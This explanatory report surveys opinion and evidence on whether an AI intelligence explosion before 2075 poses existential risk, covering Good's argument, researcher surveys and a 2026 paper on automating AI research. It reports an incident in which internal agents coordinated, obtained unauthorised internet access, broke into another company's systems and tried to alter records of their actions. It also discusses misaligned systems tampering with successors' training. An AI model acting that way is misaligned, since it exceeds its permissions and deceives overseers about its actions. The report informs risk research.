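# Whether AI researchers regard an intelligence explosion before 2075 as a major existential risk

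## The question, its terms and the year 2075

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that years of advances take months or less. The idea dates from around 1960, when no machine could do research. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that those companies aim to automate AI research more fully.

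Some people who build and study these systems think such an acceleration could end in human extinction. Others doubt that it would happen, or that it would do harm on that scale. A fair number of surveys and interviews provide evidence of how opinion divides among machine-learning researchers, specialists in AI risk, forecasters and the public. Most cover only part of the question, and the same words mean different things from one to another.

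### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this "unquestionably" followed, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

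Good's argument requires each machine to be enough better than the last at designing machines to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, but he did not argue that this would happen. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better, the sequence slows down and there is no explosion. Chan and colleagues' modern version of the argument depends largely on measurements of how these two rates compare.

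Good also thought human-level AI would be a brief stage on the way to much stronger machines. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make more people by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

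Good treated the question of whether an intelligence explosion would benefit people as separate from whether one would occur. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a good enough machine began designing its successor, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The 1965 essay opens with the hopeful claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", but its famous line about the last invention includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI, that quotations often omit both the opening sentence and the condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from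 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Good had reversed his judgement of where an explosion would lead, but in the note he did not object to the reasoning that one would occur.

### What later writers mean by an explosion

The mechanism in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, whether each system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch. The word "self" can mislead because, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop may run through a whole research operation, including human staff, automated tests and computing hardware. The loop is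 recursive because the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for making further gains. An AI system does not meet this condition just by taking over more and more research chores. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, the mechanism, from the intelligence explosion, the process it drives, and the "singularity", the supposed end state.

Researchers agree more on the mechanism of an intelligence explosion than on how much has to happen before the term applies. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it by its outcome, with human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their definition gives no figure for "rapidly."

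AI Impacts, a group that surveys authors of machine-learning papers, gave a figure for the speed-up of technological progress in general. Its survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked respondents to judge the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The speed-up discussed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is similar, with a century's worth of technology developed in a decade.

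Chan and colleagues apply the term to AI progress alone, with years of advances compressed into months or less. They note that other technology might not keep up, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, read their interviewees a definition that sets no minimum speed. In it, AI develops better AI at an increasing pace, capabilities grow exponentially, and past some point the process sustains itself without human intervention.

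These differences can change a person's answer. If a company's AI systems packed three years of AI progress into three months, while staff still had to approve every training run and drug trials took as long as they do now, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. But the process would not yet be self-sustaining in Field and colleagues' sense, and technology as a whole would be advancing nowhere near ten times faster. The size of the speed-up also matters, because a researcher could confidently expect a threefold speed-up and dismiss a tenfold one. At three times the present pace, the threshold in a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), a year of progress takes four months. At ten times the pace, it takes about five weeks.

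### Existential risk and lesser catastrophes

In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as horrible but "endurable" because humanity could recover from it.

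Extinction is the clearest case, but a definition limited to extinction would leave out other outcomes that seem about as bad. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives as examples a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence. Greaves explores a definition that would include them by counting any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition is awkward to apply because soon after a regime took over, nobody could know for certain whether its rule was permanent, and so whether the catastrophe was existential.

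The wider definition matters for AI. Chan and colleagues list both the extinction and the marginalisation of humanity as extreme results of losing control over AI systems. If people lived under machines they could never again overrule, that would fit Bostrom's definition even if the machines had killed no one. A survey question that mentions only extinction therefore leaves out some existential risks.

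Confusion in the other direction is more common, because forecasters often ask about disasters well short of extinction. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, used two thresholds, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. A "catastrophe" was an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people today. Even the Black Death might not qualify, because it took decades to kill about a fifth of humanity. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, for all causes together, the median expert in the various fields of risk put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. Among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%. Quoting the catastrophe figure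 as an extinction figure would therefore overstate the experts' estimate about threefold and the superforecasters' ninefold.

### Three probabilities in one question

For an intelligence explosion before 2075 to end in existential catastrophe, three things have to happen. AI capable enough to start an explosion has to arrive in time (call this arrival). An explosion has to follow before the date is out (explosion). And the explosion has to lead to extinction or to a permanent loss on that scale (outcome). The chance of the whole sequence is the product of the three, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

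P(sequence) = P(arrival) × P(explosion, given arrival) × P(outcome, given explosion)

In an invented example, a person assigns probabilities of 0.8 to arrival, 0.5 to explosion and 0.1 to outcome. The product is 0.04, or 4%.

Only the outcome term covers whether an explosion would be dangerous. A researcher who thinks an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone can still arrive at a tiny product if they also think that capable enough AI is a century away or that research will hit diminishing returns. Another may regard an explosion as nearly inevitable and expect it to go well, which was roughly Good's position in 1965. So a poll in which most researchers doubt that an explosion will happen doesn't show how many of them would fear one. METR's pilot study asked forecasters separately for the probability of a threefold acceleration and for the probability of extreme events if that acceleration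 had occurred.

Survey results don't fit the formula exactly, for two reasons. First, surveys usually measure arrival by asking when AI will match people at all or most work, but an explosion needs only AI that is good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think this research may well be automated before most other work, since it is largely digital and has many clear measures of success. Survey dates for human-level AI may therefore be later than the arrival of AI that could start an explosion. Second, AI could cause an existential catastrophe without an explosion, for instance after decades of steady progress. Estimates of the total risk from AI include such cases, which the formula leaves out.

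### What "significant" could mean

People who agree on the probability of a risk can still disagree about whether it is "major" or "significant", because either word can mean at least three things.

"Major" may refer to the probability that people assign to the risk. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers for the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, put it at 10% or more. The question was about advanced AI in general, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

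"Major" may also refer to rank, meaning how a risk compares with a person's other worries. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That answer doesn't include a probability, and it ranks the risk only against other AI risks, so a person could give it while worrying more about nuclear war.

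The word may also refer to the action that a risk calls for. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for an explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still want governments to treat preparation as an urgent priority. These positions are consistent because, as Greaves notes, when so much is at stake, even a tiny reduction in the probability of catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value, meaning its value weighted by the chance that it makes the difference. Someone who put the risk at 4% could reasonably consider that probability insignificant and still see the risk as a significant reason to act.

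### The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

Researchers have polled each other on these matters since the early 1970s, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence and what the effects would be. On the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines, about half of those who answered chose "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both results, along with its own survey, which covered the arrival of human-level AI, the step to superintelligence and the eventual outcome in one questionnaire.

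Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. One group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), and many of its members were critical of large claims for easy progress. Another had attended two Oxford conferences in 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most of its members were technical researchers committed to building it. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100).

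The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions (superintelligence) within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. Last, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives medians for the dates and the superintelligence estimates, and means for the outcomes.

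| Group | Responses | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 13% | 8% |
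| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the 50% date as 2040–2050 and the 90% date as 2075, which is also the year in the question, perhaps by coincidence. Both dates are somewhat early because the averages leave out respondents who ticked "never". Seven people (4.1%) ticked it for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median 90% date past 2075. The AI Impacts survey of 2023 put the 50% date at 2047, under a stricter definition in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

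The respondents thought a fast transition from HLMI to superintelligence unlikely and a slow one likely. Their median probability for a transition within 2 years, the survey's closest measure of an intelligence explosion, was 10%, or 5% among the most-cited authors. It seems that few respondents shared Good's view that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary machine intelligence, or at least that few expected anyone to get there quickly. The probability for a transition within 30 years was much higher, but it is weaker evidence that they expected an explosion, since steady progress without a feedback loop could be enough in that time.

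The most-quoted result is that the experts saw about a one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only the "extremely bad" part, 18 percentage points of the 31%, refers to existential catastrophe. The mean estimate for that part was 24% among the AGI conference-goers, 18% at PT-AI, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The overall figure is near the top of that range because the two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Because these figures are means, a minority with very high estimates can also raise them. The Greek association and the most-cited authors gave the two good outcomes a higher combined probability, 61% and 60%, than the AGI conference-goers (53%) and PT-AI (41%).

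The respondents assumed only that HLMI existed, so none of these percentages estimates the outcome term in the formula. Someone who gave 8% to existential catastrophe had averaged over futures with and without an explosion, and may have thought the risk from an explosion was far higher than 8%, or no higher than the risk from slow progress.

It is also unclear whom the answers represent. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the two more pessimistic groups, so people in those groups knew who was asking. Sceptics may have chosen not to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference and a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors,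 and three answered. Their dates for HLMI did not suggest that people who hadn't replied expected it later than those who had, but three replies are too few to settle the matter.

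## The 2026 argument that automated AI research could end in catastrophe, and the objections

Chan and colleagues' paper of September 2026 makes the most detailed recent case that an intelligence explosion could come soon and go badly. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. So the concern extends beyond people who study AI risk for a living, but the author list doesn't measure how widely machine-learning researchers share it, since people sign only papers they agree with. The paper discusses whether AI research will be automated, whether that would cause an intelligence explosion, and how the explosion would turn out, but gives no probability for any of these.

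### What AI systems already do in AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures how much of its own work AI systems do. Chan and colleagues report that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Code is a poor measure of research, and Anthropic warned that its engineers' eightfold increase in merged code since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

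OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an internal study from November 2026, reports that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google. Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on real research tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than thirty times as long. Naam's figures are compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent that finishes half of all three-hour jobs may be dependable only on much shorter ones.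 A company can also gain from an agent that often fails, if checking its work takes less time than doing it.

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress comes from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's part in the research. It was confident that the acceleration did not come simply from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the processing power used to train models).

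METR's estimate of a doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to rising spending and other inputs.

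Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the evidence would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much". Even if the estimate is right, a doubling is below the threefold threshold in METR's earlier pilot study and far below the tenfold threshold in the AI Impacts survey.

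Progress has been slower on work that requires judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

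Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI systems to be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They extrapolate from METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would move the date by less than four months. Naam's thirtyfold gap would move it by about 15 months if real research tasks followed the same trend, but Naam finds that the length of those that AI can complete grew much more slowly between June and October. Even a twenty-year delay would put the date in 2048, well before 2075.

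### How the feedback loop would work

AI progress comes from better hardware and better software, which includes algorithms, training data and research methods. Manufacturers need years to design and build new chips, but a company can use improved software almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

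The loop begins when AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts, because a company could then run many copies of them. To estimate how many, Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's and that OpenAI would leave no capacity for customers.

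This workforce would then improve the software it runs on. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, and more capable software would make each of them better at the work. The larger, more capable workforce would then improve the software further, and the cycle would repeat.

Older technologies have had loops of this kind. Computers, for example, have helped engineers design better chips, but people still did much of the work, and their number did not grow each time the chips improved. If AI research were fully automated, every improvement would enlarge the whole research workforce. Chan and colleagues think current systems cannot yet sustain an intelligence explosion through this loop, although newer ones are probably getting closer.

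### The returns to research effort

Good did not show that machines would get better at research faster than improvements became harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality enlarges the workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

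The paper's supplement derives this from a standard model in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up the search. In the model, E is proportional to A under full automation. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, defined as λ/β, must be above 1.

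Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, meaning that twice as much labour makes progress twice as fast, this simplifies to 2^(1/r − 1). The table uses the simpler formula and starts with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until progress is ten times faster |
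|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.5 months | 9 months | Never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.5 months | 2.8 months | About 3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 4.5 months | 1.2 months | About 14 months |

The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

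The paper's headline result is "tenfold within about 1.5 years", counted from when AI research is fully automated. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, holds progress back.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would come after about 23 months instead of 17.

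The uncertainty about r matters much more. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals for r (ranges that have a 90% probability of containing it, according to their analysis) were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The central estimates favour an explosion after full automation, but the data are also compatible with no explosion.

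### What might stop the loop

Critics raised the problem of diminishing returns long before anyone estimated r for AI. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, pointed out in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide better tools for making more discoveries. Yet Chollet argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the money spent on them have grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), citing economists' findings that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad added that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

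Chan and colleagues accept that ideas become harder to find, which their model represents with β, but they argue that automation would change the supply of researchers. Scientific discoveries add scientists slowly or not at all, whereas a better AI system immediately enlarges an automated workforce. Past science could therefore have slowed relative to the effort put into it even if r were above 1. This answers the analogy with science, but whether r is above 1 is still an empirical question, and the existing estimates could be too high or too low.

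These estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Most also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

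Thorstad also doubts that growth could continue for long before it met physical limits. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 but don't know when. In their model, with their average figures, progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, or a 360-fold improvement in software on the same chips. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the same acceleration would take about 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement. Even an r above 1 could therefore be too low for a tenfold acceleration, because researchers might run out of improvements first.

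Compute could stop the loop much earlier. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and twenty million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this problem. Chan and colleagues read the paper's limited data as ruling out a software explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-scale training in the same proportion.

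The reply is that experiments may not have to grow so much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would face a serious compute shortage in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips stayed the same.

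A shortage of training data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and coding, developers have avoided the problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from automatic checks of the results. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the effect.

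Biology suits automated research less well, since experiments with living things are slow and expensive. Chollet argues more generally in his essay that intelligence develops through contact with a particular environment, so a mind could not become superhuman at everything by working on itself. If he is right, automated research could produce extraordinary programmers and mathematicians without producing an AI that could outmanoeuvre governments. Chan and colleagues note that superhuman ability in a few fields could arrive long before general superhuman ability, which would give society more time to respond.

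Even a small amount of work that only people can do would limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists some likely candidates for such work: research judgement, planning experiments, and producing reliable software and results. Models also did badly on METR's judgement tasks.

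In reply, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others, in which an explosion can still happen if the automated share of the work grows fast enough. The model includes automated chip design and manufacture as well as software. It gives conditions under which research output would, in theory, grow without limit, but it doesn't show that those conditions hold. Chan and colleagues say they lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

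Training also takes time, however many researchers a company has. A leading company's largest training runs can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of software quality would take only about 16 days, so quality would have to double several times during one such run. Developers could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to reach the same level with less training, but nobody knows how much either method can achieve.

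*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a mathematical reason to take the delay seriously. In models like Chan and colleagues', capability approaches infinity at a fixed date whenever r is above 1. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it produces the models' steep acceleration. The essay shows that such a curve is impossible unless the time needed to create each generation of AI rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes at least a month, capability cannot approach infinity at a fixed date, however much better each generation is than the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this weakens the case for the most extreme explosion more than the case for compressing several years of progress into one.

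### From an explosion to a catastrophe

Chan and colleagues think faster AI research could lead indirectly to severe harm by outpacing society's ability to adapt, weakening human control over AI systems, or removing the checks that stop any one group from dominating others.

An intelligence explosion would bring forward dangers that society would otherwise have had years to prepare for, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. AI might help defenders as much as attackers, but not in every field. It could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Defence has a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where both sides work mainly with software.

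Most of these harms would not be existential in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could recover from unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. An engineered pandemic might qualify, although even a very deadly one could fall far short of extinction. The lack of time to adapt would also make the other two dangers worse.

Losing control of AI systems is the most direct route to the extinction or marginalisation of humanity. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer opportunities to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. Developers don't yet know how to use AI systems reliably to supervise other AI systems. A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successors, and the fault might spread to every later generation. Larger jumps between generations would leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of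 moderately powerful systems.

Chan and colleagues' main example of failed containment comes from 2026. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. This is good evidence that agents can escape their intended limits while pursuing an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that more capable agents would try to take power from humanity, which would involve different aims and far greater obstacles.

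Present systems seem to be some way from causing that kind of disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people or a single state. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Officials or company executives with secret access to the best AI systems could use those systems against the institutions meant to limit their power. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to stay in power. Any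 of these outcomes would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why an intelligence explosion might do less damage. AI could speed up safety research too. If capabilities spread quickly to other companies and countries, no single group might gain a decisive advantage. Other technology might also lag behind AI.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

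The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give most weight to the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability changing the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed the world over decades as organisations learned to use them. Their examples were electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). A laboratory could therefore make a breakthrough in months while the rest of the world changed much more slowly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) likewise argues that even if there were an explosion inside AI companies, businesses would still have to redesign their work and governments would still have to acquire expertise.

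Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the argument that greater intelligence leads to a loss of control. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people decide how much of it to give a machine. An AI system would have to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone put it in charge of something important. A passage that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and adds that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. On this view, ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and strict limits on access could keep even a very capable system under control.

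The comparison with electricity works best for the parts of the economy that adopt technology slowly, but AI companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Slow adoption elsewhere may even increase some dangers, because a criminal could release an AI-designed virus before hospitals and governments had modernised enough to defend against it.

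The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the argument about power, since the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security, which they recommend, would have prevented it. The disagreement is then about whether such safeguards would still work against systems that were far more capable than the people who designed them and were improving every few weeks. Evidence from present systems can't settle that. According to daily.dev's summary of a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor find so little middle ground with people who expect an explosion because each side starts from different assumptions about how technology affects society.

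They also object to estimates of extinction risk, and this objection would apply even if an explosion were likely. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they considered three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third way is personal judgement, but a good record in forecasting ordinary events does not show that someone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

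Chan and colleagues try to supply part of the missing theory with their work on r, but it covers only the explosion itself. They have no similar model of how likely an explosion would be to end in extinction or permanent loss of control, so the objection to putting a number on that probability still stands. The objection applies equally to confident claims that the risk is negligible. People often have to act without a reliable probability, and Chan and colleagues' proposal that companies report how far they have automated AI research would be useful at almost any level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour gathering better evidence. A poorly supported estimate is a bigger problem for more burdensome measures, such as the limits on the pace of AI progress that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider.

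## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors, 2016 to 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction risk applies directly to surveys, because respondents usually have little more than personal judgement to go on. Their answers are weak evidence of what will happen but much better evidence of what researchers think. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published machine-learning papers nearly the same questions.

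Katja Grace, who led all three rounds, also ran one in 2024 but seems not to have published the results. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that they "should be out soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that Grace wrote in October 2025, still described them as "coming soon", and the AI Impacts blog lists no 2024 results. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023. They predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, and many respondents may have changed their minds since.

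### Who took part

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, to take its surveys. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the group contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

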